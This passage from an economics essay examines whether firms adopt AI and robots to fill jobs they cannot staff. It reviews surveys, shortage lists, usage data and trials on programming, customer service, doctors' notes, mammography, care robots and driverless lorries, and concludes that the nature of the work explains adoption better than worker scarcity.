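*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the companies that cut back on hiring expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. One introduced an AI agent that checks documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Since it had planned to hire these reviewers, it presumably expected to find them. Another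 company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now search its databases themselves.

About a third of the reductions came from leaving jobs empty after people resigned. These vacancies influenced where companies used AI, but not because workers were scarce. When someone resigns, a company can replace them with software without paying redundancy or upsetting anyone, which lowers the integration cost. Jobs that people often leave are therefore easier to replace with software, even if dozens of people apply for each opening. A researcher who counted unfilled jobs at these companies might conclude that a shortage had caused the automation, when the companies had stopped trying to hire.

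Contractors are even easier to drop. Nine of the companies cut outsourced work, including software development, customer service and legal work, and Faisal notes that offshore contractors were particularly affected. Firms send work abroad more often because labour there is cheap than because they cannot find enough programmers at home, and they would not save money this way if workers were scarce there too.

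Some experts resisted when managers tried to automate parts of their work. Resistance is a problem for a firm that wants to use AI where skills are scarcest, because it may need those experts to explain the work and check the results, and it cannot easily replace them if they refuse. A shortage can therefore raise the cost of integrating AI as well as the savings from using it.

### What workers would like to hand over

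One executive interviewed by Anthropic discovered that staff were hiding how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the extra ten hours a week walking their dogs. If workers chose which tasks to give to AI, they might start with the ones they most disliked.

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, compared what workers wanted AI to do with what start-ups were building. The researchers, mostly at Stanford University, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations how much they wanted AI to take over their tasks, 844 in all. They also asked AI specialists how well AI could do each task. Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work.

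Shao and colleagues then matched the tasks to start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a prominent technology investor. About 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers had little wish to automate. Shao and colleagues see this as a sign that investment is going to the wrong places. But for more than half of the tasks, workers did not favour automation, so start-ups that ignored their wishes could easily have reached 41% or higher. The start-ups seem to have been largely indifferent to what workers wanted, rather than opposed to it.

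They also used the Anthropic Economic Index, in which the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of the use of Claude's website in the winter of 2024–25. Any ten occupations would account for about 1.25% if use were spread evenly across the roughly 800 that the government lists.

Dull work is one reason people leave jobs, so start-ups looking for shortages would probably have paid more attention to it, even though the tasks workers dislike are not necessarily in jobs that employers struggle to fill. Software companies and offices are easy to sell software to, which is a simpler reason for start-ups to build what they do.

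### Programmers became easier to hire

Programming is the most common business use in Anthropic's records. This could be because programmers were scarce or because their work was cheap to automate. But the shortage of programmers eased before AI could do much of their work, which is some evidence against the shortage explanation.

American demand for programmers peaked in early 2022, when the job site Indeed had more than twice as many software job postings as before the pandemic. Postings then fell steeply as interest rates rose and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. By the end of 2023 postings were below their pre-pandemic level. The decline was well under way when ChatGPT appeared, and the coding tools of that time mostly suggested the next few lines of a program.

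AI became much better at programming after that. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites results from SWE-Bench, a test in which AI systems try to fix real software problems. The systems solved 4.4% in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. AI may have prolonged or deepened the slump, especially for young programmers, but it cannot have been the original cause.

Firms used AI for more programming as programmers became easier to hire, which suggests that a shortage of programmers wasn't their main reason for automating the work. In August 2025, computing made up 44% of Claude's API traffic, while Indeed had roughly a third fewer software job advertisements than before the pandemic. Coding's share of the traffic kept growing into 2026.

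An example with invented numbers shows how the decision rule can explain this. Suppose a programmer earns $64 an hour and that in early 2022 the difficulty of hiring added a shortage cost of $30. If AI's code needed so much correction that an hour's worth of programming cost $120, a firm would lose $26 an hour by using it. Suppose that by 2025 the shortage cost has disappeared, but AI can do the same work for $20, including checking. The firm now saves $44 an hour by using AI, because the cost of AI has fallen by $100 and the shortage cost by only $30.

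Programming also has unusually low integration costs. Most software firms already keep their code in one place and have automatic tests that catch many mistakes. The people who install the tool are often the ones who will use it.

The shortage may have mattered more when the tools were being invented. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, released a preview of its coding assistant Copilot in June 2021, when programmers were scarce and employers would pay a lot to make them faster. But AI developers are programmers themselves and might have started with their own work anyway.

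Some kinds of programmer were still hard to find, judging by the OECD's list of shortage sectors, and AI may have made experienced engineers more sought after. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions made up a falling share of the company's technical hiring as its AI agents spread. By August 2026, the agents employees used interactively were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and hiring managers were giving more weight to judgement.

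Anthropic is well known and probably has no trouble attracting junior applicants. If so, AI reduced its need for the people who were easiest to hire, while the time of those who could judge the results became scarcer. Anthropic is not a typical employer, but we would expect the opposite pattern if a firm had first automated the work of its scarcest employees.

### Customer service

Customer service jobs, by contrast, pay little, and most require little formal training. In 2024 the median American customer service representative earned about $21 an hour and the median software developer about $64, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Call centres often recruit, but mainly to replace the many people who leave. Many companies had already moved the work to countries with lower wages.

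Businesses use AI heavily for customer service. According to the March report in Anthropic's series, uses such as automated help with payments and bills are common in the API data. As a result, customer service representatives score highly on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. The measure uses the government's lists of tasks for each occupation. It combines estimates of which tasks a language model could help someone do at least twice as fast with records of what people use Claude for. A high score does not prove that AI has replaced anyone, because a company may use AI to answer questions at night that nobody answered before.

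Automating an hour of customer service saves only a third as much in wages as automating an hour of programming. But a large company may answer the same few questions hundreds of thousands of times a year, so it can spread the integration cost over many answers. The customer's details are usually in a database already. The answers are also short. In Appel and colleagues' data, responding to complaints was among the tasks with the shortest outputs, at about 40% of the average length.

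Programmers and customer service representatives differ in pay, training and how hard they are to hire. But both jobs involve a lot of work that arrives as text and requires only information that is already on a computer. These similarities are a better explanation than worker shortages for why businesses use AI in both jobs.

Even if an AI assistant is cheap to run, a business can still underestimate the cost of automating customer service by not allowing enough for the effects of poor service. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting customer service staff again.

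## Do firms that cannot fill jobs adopt more AI?

Surveys that ask the same firms about both their vacancies and their AI use test the scarcity argument better than records of AI use alone. The most direct evidence, from Germany, supports the argument, but less strongly than its best-known figures suggest.

### Unfilled jobs in Germany

*Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández, 2026) uses a yearly survey of German firms in manufacturing, utilities and business services. In 2018 the firms reported how many of their 2017 job openings had stayed empty, taken longer than planned to fill, or gone to someone without the required skills. About 37% of firms had at least one such opening. In 2019 the firms reported whether they used AI. The study excludes firms that had adopted AI before 2017, so that the hiring trouble would come before the adoption.

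Only 86 of the 2,973 firms had adopted AI. Adopters included 46 of the 1,095 firms with hiring trouble (4.2%) and 40 of the 1,878 other firms (2.1%). Nearly half of the adopters therefore had no trouble hiring.

The firms with hiring trouble were also about twice as large, typically with 39 employees rather than 19. Larger firms have more posts to fill and can spread the cost of AI over more work. When Carioli and colleagues controlled for size, age, research spending, the share of graduates on the staff, recent purchases of new machinery, and sector, the gap in AI adoption shrank from 2.1 percentage points to 1.2. If shortages had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

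Carioli and colleagues base their main results on the number of problem openings. A firm of average size with none had a 2.4% chance of adopting AI. Five problem openings added 2.2 percentage points to that chance, whereas successfully hiring five people added only 0.2. This tenfold difference exaggerates the importance of hiring difficulty relative to growth, because they measured both staff and problem openings in logarithms, so the estimated effects depend on proportional changes. Five extra people are a modest increase for a firm of 30, while five problem openings are the average among firms that have any. In the simplest version of their calculation, a 10% increase in staff raises the chance of adoption slightly more than a 10% increase in problem openings.

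For comparison, a firm that spent 10% of its sales on research and development was also about 2.2 percentage points more likely to adopt AI than a firm that spent nothing.

### Bankrupt neighbours and local vacancies

A growing firm may buy AI and also struggle to hire, so Carioli and colleagues looked for differences in hiring trouble caused by factors outside the firm. Economists call such factors instruments.

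Carioli and colleagues used two instruments to predict each firm's hiring trouble. The first was the number of people who worked for firms in the same district that went bankrupt in 2017. When a large employer fails, its staff look for new jobs and neighbouring firms can hire more easily, but those neighbours have no obvious reason to buy AI because of the failure. The second was the average number of vacancies at firms in the same district and the same narrow industry, which compete for the same people. The predicted hiring trouble went with AI adoption, and the effect was larger than in the simpler comparison.

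| Firms compared | Extra chance of using AI with any hiring trouble |
|---|---|
| 2019, no adjustments | 2.1 points |
| 2019, allowing for size, research, sector and so on | 1.2 points |
| 2019, using the two instruments as well | 6.2 points |
| Later surveys (2021, 2023 and 2025), same adjustments, no instruments | 4.2 points |
| Later surveys, only firms without AI by 2019 | 4.3 points |

The 6.2-point estimate is hard to believe. Applied to all 1,095 firms with hiring trouble, it would mean that shortages caused 68 firms to adopt AI, when only 46 of these firms adopted it. However, the method estimates the effect only for firms whose hiring trouble depends on local conditions, and the effect could be larger for them than for others. The 1.2-point estimate is more plausible, and would mean that shortages caused about 13 of the 86 adoptions.

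The instrumental-variable result depends almost entirely on local vacancies, because the bankruptcies predict hiring trouble only weakly. But an industry can have many vacancies because it is booming. A district full of fast-growing software firms would have many vacancies and use a lot of AI, even if the firms filled every job on time. Carioli and colleagues compared firms within 16 broad sectors, which does not rule this out.

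The average also seems to include the firm's own vacancies, since it was above zero for every firm with hiring trouble. If the survey covered only two or three firms in an industry and district, the instrument would largely reflect the firm's own decision to hire, which it was meant to exclude.

### Firms that wanted graduates

Having more hard-to-fill openings was linked to AI adoption only among firms looking for graduates. The link was also concentrated in firms that wanted science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) skills.

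Carioli and colleagues think firms may be using AI to cope with a lack of highly skilled people, perhaps by having less qualified staff use it to do some of the experts' work. This is close to what Autor hopes for. If they are right, firms wanted AI for more than routine work.

Plans to adopt AI may instead have caused the shortages. A firm that planned to introduce AI in 2018 might well have advertised for data scientists in 2017 and struggled to find them. The fact that 54% of adopters had put AI into products or services makes this more likely. A manufacturer that adds image recognition to the cameras it sells needs engineers to develop it, and the AI does not fill an empty post. About 55% used AI to automate their processes (firms could name several uses), which is closer to what the scarcity argument describes. But the survey did not ask whether AI did the work of the missing staff.

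The survey also recorded which qualifications a firm was looking for, but not which of its jobs stayed empty. A firm that easily hired an engineer but could not find a driver would therefore count as having hiring trouble and wanting STEM skills.

Under either explanation, the result counts against the idea that AI will fill whatever jobs are vacant. Firms that were short of staff but were not looking for graduates had the same reason to automate, yet they were no more likely to adopt AI. They may have been like the lettuce growers after 1964, who had a real shortage but no suitable machine to buy.

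### The later surveys

In 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release, adopters mostly used image recognition and machine learning, and fewer than a third used AI that interprets language. Carioli and colleagues therefore followed 2,183 of the firms through the surveys of 2021, 2023 and 2025, the last of which covers 2022 to 2024. Firms that had trouble hiring in 2017 were 4.2 percentage points more likely to report using AI in at least one of these surveys.

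This makes it less likely that the first result arose by chance among 86 firms. It is still unclear whether the link holds for chatbots, because Carioli and colleagues combined the three surveys. The doubling seen in 2019 has probably not lasted, since AI became much more common. Carioli and colleagues cite European figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 7% in 2021 to 13% in 2024.

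A job that was hard to fill in 2017 can hardly be the reason a firm bought AI in 2023. The same firms may have kept struggling to hire, or some lasting quality, such as ambition or a good position in a growing market, may have led them both to advertise more jobs and to try new technology. The later results do not use the instruments, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Carioli and colleagues also conclude that having any shortage matters more than how large it is, but they compare two estimates in different units. For a firm with five hard-to-fill openings, both estimates imply that adoption is between four and five percentage points more likely, so they hardly differ. A real difference would be surprising if shortages were a reason to automate, because a firm that lacks 20 people loses more than a firm that lacks one.

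### What small firms report

Another approach is to ask firms that already use AI whether it has helped with a shortage. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* surveyed more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries in late 2024. Unlike the German survey of 2019, it covered generative AI, which 31% of the firms used.

Among AI users whose staff had recently lacked some skill or experience, 39% said AI had helped make up for it. Only a quarter of users with a worker shortage said AI had helped with that, according to the OECD policy brief *AI and skills*. The difference makes sense, since a chatbot can help a shop assistant write a contract but cannot serve customers in the meantime.

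These percentages cover only firms that had the problem. Nearly two in five of all the firms had faced a worker shortage in the previous two years. If AI users faced shortages about as often, AI helped with a shortage at roughly one in ten of all users. By comparison, 65% of users said that AI had improved their employees' performance.

Among users, 83% said that AI had not changed how many staff they needed, while 9% needed fewer and 6% needed more. This suggests that AI rarely did the work of an empty post, which should have reduced the number of staff a firm needed. A third said that AI had reduced the workload of their staff, or of the owner in a one-person business. An overworked team may therefore feel that AI has eased a shortage, even if the firm still wants to hire. And 14% said that they relied less on outside contractors, who, like the freelancers in Ramp's payment records, are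 often easy to find.

The firms' uses of AI also fit poorly with filling vacancies. The OECD reported in a 2025 paper for the G7 governments that firms used AI most in marketing and sales, and that only 29% of users had it in their core activities. It also found that simple, one-off and trivial tasks were more common than complex, recurring and important ones. A vacancy is usually for work that recurs every day. A bakery that cannot find a baker may still use a chatbot to write its advertisements, and a survey would then record both a shortage and AI use even though the two are unrelated.

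Firm size complicates this comparison too. The largest of these firms were the most likely to report a shortage or a lack of skills, and one-person companies were half as likely as the largest firms to use generative AI. Larger firms would therefore tend both to report these problems and to use generative AI, even if shortages did not affect AI use.

According to the OECD's brief, small firms in Japan were the most likely of those in the seven countries to say that AI helped with shortages, but the least likely to use it. In Japan, 24% of small firms used AI, compared with 39% in Germany.

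Firms that did not use generative AI answered much like those that did. About 42% thought it could help them with a lack of skills, and 24% thought it could help with a shortage of workers. Their most common reason for not using it, which 57% gave, was that it did not suit their work.

### Why firms say they adopt

AI can help with a shortage even if the firm bought it for another reason. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) comes closer to measuring firms' motives. It reports a survey of 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, conducted between late 2025 and early 2026, in which 61% of firms used AI. Automation (42%) and access to wider markets (33%) were among the most common answers to a question about the benefits of digital tools in general.

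Firms that give automation as a reason for using AI may want to replace workers they cannot find or to save money on workers they could easily find. Many firms cite wider markets, which is a clearer sign that they are thinking about sales. Among firms that used ready-made AI tools, 70% used them for marketing. Firms with AI adapted to their own business used it most often to predict demand (39%).

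One result in the survey supports the scarcity argument. Among firms that lacked digital skills, 21% used generative AI to make up for it, compared with 29% that hired consultants. AI was one of several ways to manage without a specialist, and a cheap one for firms that could never have offered a specialist a full-time job.

These firms are not typical. Bianchini and colleagues found them through online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten, and 42% were retailers, so their interest in marketing is unsurprising. More than two-thirds of the answers came from Japan, although the averages weight each country equally.

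### Who can respond to a shortage

Some firms are much better able than others to respond to a shortage by automating. *The firm side of labour shortages* (Filippucci, Laengle and Marcolin) covers employers in 34 OECD countries, Brazil and South Africa. At less productive firms, the cause of shortages was again low pay and poor conditions. Highly productive firms lacked people with particular skills, and responded by automating, reorganising the work and training their staff.

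This fits the German finding that the firms adopting AI were those looking for graduates. A warehouse that pays badly and cannot keep its staff may have a larger shortage, but it is less likely to have the managers, data and money that a new system requires. In the decision rule, both its shortage cost and its integration cost are high.

More productive firms also tend to adopt more AI. In Germany in 2018, the share of firms using AI was 120% higher among the most productive tenth than among the least productive tenth, according to the OECD's paper for the G7. Carioli and colleagues controlled for research spending and graduates but not for productivity, so some of the effect they attribute to shortages may come from good management.

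### Does AI cause shortages or cure them?

AI can also change how many jobs stay empty, which makes it harder to tell cause from effect. Dorville, Filippucci and Marcolin (2025), in *How do structural trends affect labour shortages and mismatch?*, compared 34 sectors in 26 countries. Shortages fell where labour-replacing AI spread, even though digitalisation in general made hiring harder.

If AI quickly does the work of missing staff, firms that use it will report fewer vacancies, and a survey will understate how much shortages encourage adoption. The German survey largely avoided this problem by asking about vacancies first and AI later.

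A smaller shortage does not necessarily mean that AI filled empty posts. Dorville and colleagues measured shortages by labour market tightness, which the OECD defines as the number of vacancies per unemployed person. This ratio falls when AI fills a vacant clerical post, but also when it replaces an employed clerk, who then starts looking for another job.

A shortage of skilled staff can also prevent firms from adopting AI. Half of the small firms without generative AI said their employees lacked the skills to use it. In an earlier OECD survey, about 40% of employers in manufacturing and finance cited a lack of skills as a barrier.

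## Does AI reach the occupations with the worst shortages?

Surveys of firms can show that a company had trouble hiring and also used AI, but they rarely show which jobs stayed empty. Official shortage lists name the occupations, so researchers can compare them with records of AI use job by job. In Europe, shortages and AI use overlap little. The most widespread shortages are in medicine, the building and metal trades, and driving, while language models are used mostly for office work.

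### The European list

The European Labour Authority, an EU agency, asks national employment services every year which occupations have too few workers and which have too many. *Report on labour shortages and surpluses 2025* (Fischer-Barnicol, Lechtenfeld and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest survey, in which 28 countries reported shortages and 25 reported surpluses. Of 436 occupations, 24 were short of workers in more than half of the countries.

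Thirteen of the 24 occupations are building, metal, electrical and repair trades, such as electricians, welders and plumbers. Five are in health, three in food preparation and two in heavy vehicle driving. The last is electrical engineering, the only one of the 24 done mainly at a desk. Specialist doctors have the worst shortage. Twenty-two countries reported it, and more than half of them rated it as severe.

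The list is a rough guide, because each country decides what to call a shortage. Bulgaria counts any occupation with fewer than 20 jobseekers per vacancy, whereas Austria requires fewer than 1.4. No country reported using wage growth, the measure closest to Arrow and Capron's theory, so some of these shortages may reflect poor pay. Some occupations also have shortages in some countries and surpluses in others. For example, 11 countries lacked cleaners, while 16 had too many. But nurses, welders, plumbers and lorry drivers have been near the top of the list for several years, so their shortages are probably not a quirk of one year's data.

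### Where AI is in use

In March 2026 Anthropic scored American occupations on observed exposure, its measure of how much of a job's work people already do with Claude. Tasks that people hand over completely count in full, and tasks they do with Claude's help count for half. Anthropic weights each task by the time it takes.

Suppose a clerk spends 50% of the week entering data, which Claude does alone, 30% writing letters with Claude's help, and 20% greeting visitors. The clerk's exposure is the 50% Claude does alone plus half of the 30% it helps with, or 65%.

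This table sets the five most exposed American occupations beside the most common European shortages and surpluses.

| Most widespread shortages (countries out of 28) | Most widespread surpluses (countries out of 25) | Highest observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist doctors (22) | Graphic and multimedia designers (19) | Computer programmers (75%) |
| Welders and flame cutters (22) | Cleaners in offices and hotels (16) | Customer service representatives (70%) |
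| Electricians (21) | General office clerks (15) | Data entry keyers (67%) |
| Nurses (20) | Secretaries (15) | Medical record specialists (67%) |
| Plumbers (20) | Shop sales assistants (14) | Market research analysts and marketing specialists (65%) |

Information security analysts (49%) and computer support specialists (47%) complete the top ten, according to CBS News. The only health workers on the list are medical record specialists, who organise and code patient records and seldom provide treatment.

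Thirty percent of American workers had no measurable exposure to AI, including cooks and motorcycle mechanics. Seventeen European countries had a shortage of cooks, and 16 had a shortage of vehicle mechanics, a category that includes motorcycle mechanics on the European list.

Anthropic's measure probably understates how much people use AI, since it covers only Claude. In the survey for Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), people said AI could do more of their work than their occupation's score suggested. A cook who asks a chatbot for a menu may count as unexposed. But other measures rank occupations similarly. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics used five outside measures to sort occupations into four levels of AI exposure. Plumbers come near the bottom of several such rankings, according to Nordqvist's *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (2026). The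 bureau also expects demand for electricians, home care aides and cooks to keep growing until 2035.

### Where the lists meet

Computing is the main area where heavy AI use and worker shortages can coincide. No computing occupation is among Europe's 24 widespread shortages, but some countries lack these workers. The Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus faces major labour gaps in tech and tourism sectors* (2026) lists software developers and systems analysts among the country's most severe shortages, alongside nurses, midwives and bus drivers. If shortages determined where AI is used, it should help Cypriot nurses and bus drivers about as much as programmers.

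AI use overlaps more with worker surpluses than with shortages. Office clerks, secretaries, designers and translators all do work that language and image models can help with, and each was in surplus in more than half of the countries with data on surpluses. AI may have caused some of these surpluses, as Fischer-Barnicol and colleagues suggest for designers and interpreters, so the overlap doesn't necessarily show that AI goes to occupations where workers were already plentiful.

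AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the clerical surpluses, though. Clerks and secretaries were already in surplus in editions of the list from before ChatGPT, and employment in most of these jobs grew between 2021 and 2024. General office clerks were an exception, and AI may have reduced demand for them. Cleaners are also in surplus, even though chatbots can't do their work. So the type of work explains where AI goes much better than the number of spare workers does.

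Pay and gender fit the same pattern. Before ChatGPT's release, the quarter of American workers most exposed to AI earned 47% more on average than those with no exposure, and were 16 percentage points more likely to be women. In Europe, women hold about 70% of the jobs in occupations with widespread surpluses, but just over a quarter of those in occupations with widespread shortages.

Workers in short supply also have tasks that AI could do but mostly doesn't. For example, researchers rate authorising repeat prescriptions as something a language model could speed up, but Anthropic had not seen Claude doing it. Legal limits, special software and the need for someone to check the result can keep such a task with the doctor. Even in computing, where AI use is heaviest, Claude covered only 33% of the work, though a language model could in theory cover 94%.

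The most obvious way for AI to help in hands-on jobs is by reducing paperwork. If a plumber spends 10% of the week on quotes and invoices and AI halves that, the plumber gains 5% of the week for plumbing. Across a firm with 20 plumbers, this adds up to about one extra plumber, which is useful but would not fill several vacancies.

### Robots can do the work but cost too much

Doing more than the paperwork requires a machine that can act in the physical world. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that physical tasks take up 46% of American working time and that today's robots can perform about three-quarters of them, or 34% of all working time. That figure includes tasks that robots can do only in limited settings. The study divides settings into those designed for robots, such as assembly lines, fairly orderly ones, such as warehouses, and unpredictable ones, such as public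 roads.

Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to robots. In nursing and general repair, robots can do little of the work even in highly controlled surroundings, because much of it requires close contact with people or dexterity that robots lack. Existing machines could therefore do more to ease the shortage of lorry drivers than the shortage of nurses.

Cost rules out most of the rest, because robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. A Korean news report, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), says robots can already compete on cost in some jobs, including packing, where they can do 97% of the tasks. Packing is not one of the 24 occupations with widespread shortages in Europe.

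Factories have used welding robots for decades, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished work. According to 최, automating these tasks as well would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Under the decision rule, the robot would break even only if the shortage cost the firm four times the wage, leaving aside integration costs.

The study's other estimates show that a shortage would change the total only slightly. If robots were 20% cheaper, the share of working time for which they are competitive would rise from 0.3% to about 0.8%. A shortage cost equal to a quarter of the wage in every occupation would have the same effect, because making an hour of work worth 25% more changes a firm's decision as much as making the robot 20% cheaper.

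Anthropic also estimates that the share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year. By then, robots would cost about 30% of today's price. For the same tasks to be worth automating now, an hour of work would have to be worth about 3.4 times the wage. The shortage would therefore have to cost employers 2.4 times the wage, and few lose that much from an empty post.

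Robot prices could fall faster than in the past, particularly if firms start making robots in much larger numbers. But lower prices would not be enough to automate nursing, because robots can't yet do most of the tasks. Robots' abilities have also grown slowly: each year they have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do before. They still can't do about a quarter of physical work, so this rate amounts to roughly half a percentage point of all physical work a year.

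### Writing doctors' notes

Observed exposure counts only what people do with a language model, mainly Claude. Hospitals, care homes and haulage firms also buy specialised AI products, some of which reach workers in short supply. The best-tested are AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Scribes fit both explanations of where automation goes, since doctors top the European shortage list and also spend hours a week on text.

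In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use one of two AI scribes or to work as usual. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note than the control group. Those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Notes usually took only four or five minutes, so even Nabla saved less than half a minute per patient, or under ten minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients.

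Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of the visits included in these averages, so the saving was probably larger when they did. They also reported occasional clinically significant mistakes in the drafts, so someone has to read each one carefully.

Afshar and colleagues (2025) found a bigger saving in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being*. They gave an AI scribe to 66 doctors and other practitioners at the University of Wisconsin's health system in random order, and compared those who had it with those still waiting. The scribe saved about half an hour of documentation a day and made the practitioners less exhausted.

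A doctor could see one or two more patients in half an hour, but one who used to finish notes at home in the evening may just stop working earlier. Neither trial was designed to test whether patients got more appointments. Less exhausted doctors may be less likely to quit or cut their hours, which would also ease a shortage, but that effect would take years to show and both trials lasted only months.

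An AI scribe writes the doctor's notes, which is easier than examining patients and deciding on treatment. Patients are waiting for that harder work, which the doctor still has to do. The shortage of doctors does make the scribe more valuable, because a doctor's time is expensive and hard to replace. But AI takes on the notes first because they are text, the doctor can check them at once, and one supplier can sell the same product to thousands of clinics.

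### Reading mammograms

In breast screening, AI has taken over some of the skilled work of radiologists, who are in short supply. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

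Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, although that difference could have been due to chance. The trial is strong evidence against the main worry about dropping a reader, which is that the remaining one will miss more cancers.

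Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported earlier results from the same trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. They counted 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without, a 44% reduction in reading work that is far larger than the saving from any scribe.

A radiologist can read about 50 screening mammograms an hour, so 48,444 fewer readings save only about 970 hours, or a little over half a year of one radiologist's time, for about 53,000 women. Some of that time goes to the extra cancers found in the AI group, each of which needs further scans and a biopsy. Radiologists do many of these procedures themselves, without help from the software.

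Screening is also the easiest part of a breast radiologist's work to automate. Every woman has the same kind of image taken, nearly all the images are normal, and the first decision is only whether to call her back. Where two people already read each image, clinics could drop one reader and still have a person check it. American clinics usually have just one radiologist read each mammogram, so they could not save time this way, even if they were very short of radiologists.

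The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gained nothing from accurate AI predictions, and they still had to read every image, whereas the Swedish programme changed who read which images. A shortage gives a hospital a reason to reorganise its work in this way, but doing so saves work only if there is a step the hospital can safely remove.

### Care robots in Japan

Japan is the hardest test for the scarcity argument because its nursing homes need people for physical care. Since the early 2010s, the government has supported robots that lift residents, bathe them, help them use the toilet and monitor them at night. Prefectures (regional governments) later helped nursing homes buy the robots, some more generously than others.

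Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used these differences in subsidies as an instrument for robot adoption in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), because homes that buy robots may be better run or shorter of staff. They found that robots led homes to employ more care workers and nurses, mostly on flexible contracts such as part-time ones, and to have less trouble keeping staff.

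This method works only if the subsidies affected staffing through robots alone. A prefecture with a serious shortage might have subsidised robots generously and also spent more on recruiting carers, in which case any effect of the recruitment spending would be wrongly attributed to the robots.

Nursing homes with robots employed more people, so the robots did not fill empty posts the way a tomato harvester replaced pickers. They seem to have made the job easier to do and to stay in. In a later study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston followed homes over time and found that monitoring robots had the strongest link with staffing and retention. These are mostly sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed. Care workers in homes with robots shifted towards tasks that need human contact, and the homes used fewer physical restraints.

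So the sensors took over checking on residents, which is much easier for a machine than lifting or washing them. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright, who spent months in a Japanese care home, describes its trial of a lifting robot. The robot spared workers' backs, but they stopped using it after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took too long, and time was their scarcest resource.

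It is also unclear whether the robots reduced Japan's overall shortage of carers. If a home with sensors attracts a part-time carer from the home next door, the national shortage stays the same. It falls only if the easier work keeps people who would otherwise have left care or attracts people who would otherwise never have joined. Comparing homes cannot show whether the extra carers came from other homes or would otherwise not have been working in care.

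Subsidies can direct automation to jobs with worker shortages, but mainly when a machine is already close to worth buying. Suppose bed sensors cost a care home $30,000 a year and save 1,500 hours of night rounds at $18 an hour. The home would lose $3,000 a year. If the government paid half the cost, the home would gain $12,000 a year. A robot that costs $150 for every hour of work it saves would still lose the home money at half price.

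With these numbers, a home with a shortage cost above $2 an hour would have bought the sensors without the subsidy. The subsidy changes the decision only for homes with little or no shortage, so public money can spread automation through an occupation that is short of workers without reaching the employers who need it most. Funding the development of a better lifting robot could matter more in the long run, but the government has also funded this since the programme began, and homes have mostly chosen sensors.

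### Driverless lorries

Driverless lorries are the closest match to the idea that automation goes to jobs with worker shortages. Nineteen European countries were short of heavy lorry drivers in 2025, and the occupation is one of the largest with a shortage, making up more than 1% of all jobs. A driverless lorry does the driving itself, and long-haul jobs involve little else.

Aurora, an American company, began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, although the software still did all the driving. It then added much longer routes west to El Paso and Phoenix. American law limits truck drivers to 11 hours of driving before a long rest, so software that can keep going has a particular advantage on a journey of about 1,000 miles.

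These routes are easy to automate for reasons unrelated to hiring. Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, its weather is mostly mild, and its motorways are long, straight and full of freight. Driverless lorries can run between depots near the motorway, while human drivers handle the city streets. The reported shortage is much more widespread in Europe, but the first commercial driverless routes did not open there.

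The case of Kodiak, another American company, better supports the scarcity argument. Its driverless lorries carry sand to oil wells in the Permian Basin, a remote part of Texas and New Mexico where work goes on day and night and drivers are hard to attract. But much of the driving is on private roads with little traffic, so it is also easier to automate.

The shortage of truck drivers is disputed. The American Trucking Associations, which represents employers, put it at about 80,000 drivers in 2021. Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco (2019), in *Is the U.S. labor market for truck drivers broken?*, found that the market works about as well as those for other manual jobs, and that higher pay attracts new drivers as one would expect. Long-distance trucking does have unusually high turnover. Large carriers have often had to replace the equivalent of nearly their whole workforce in a year, because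 drivers spend weeks away from home and go unpaid for much of their waiting time.

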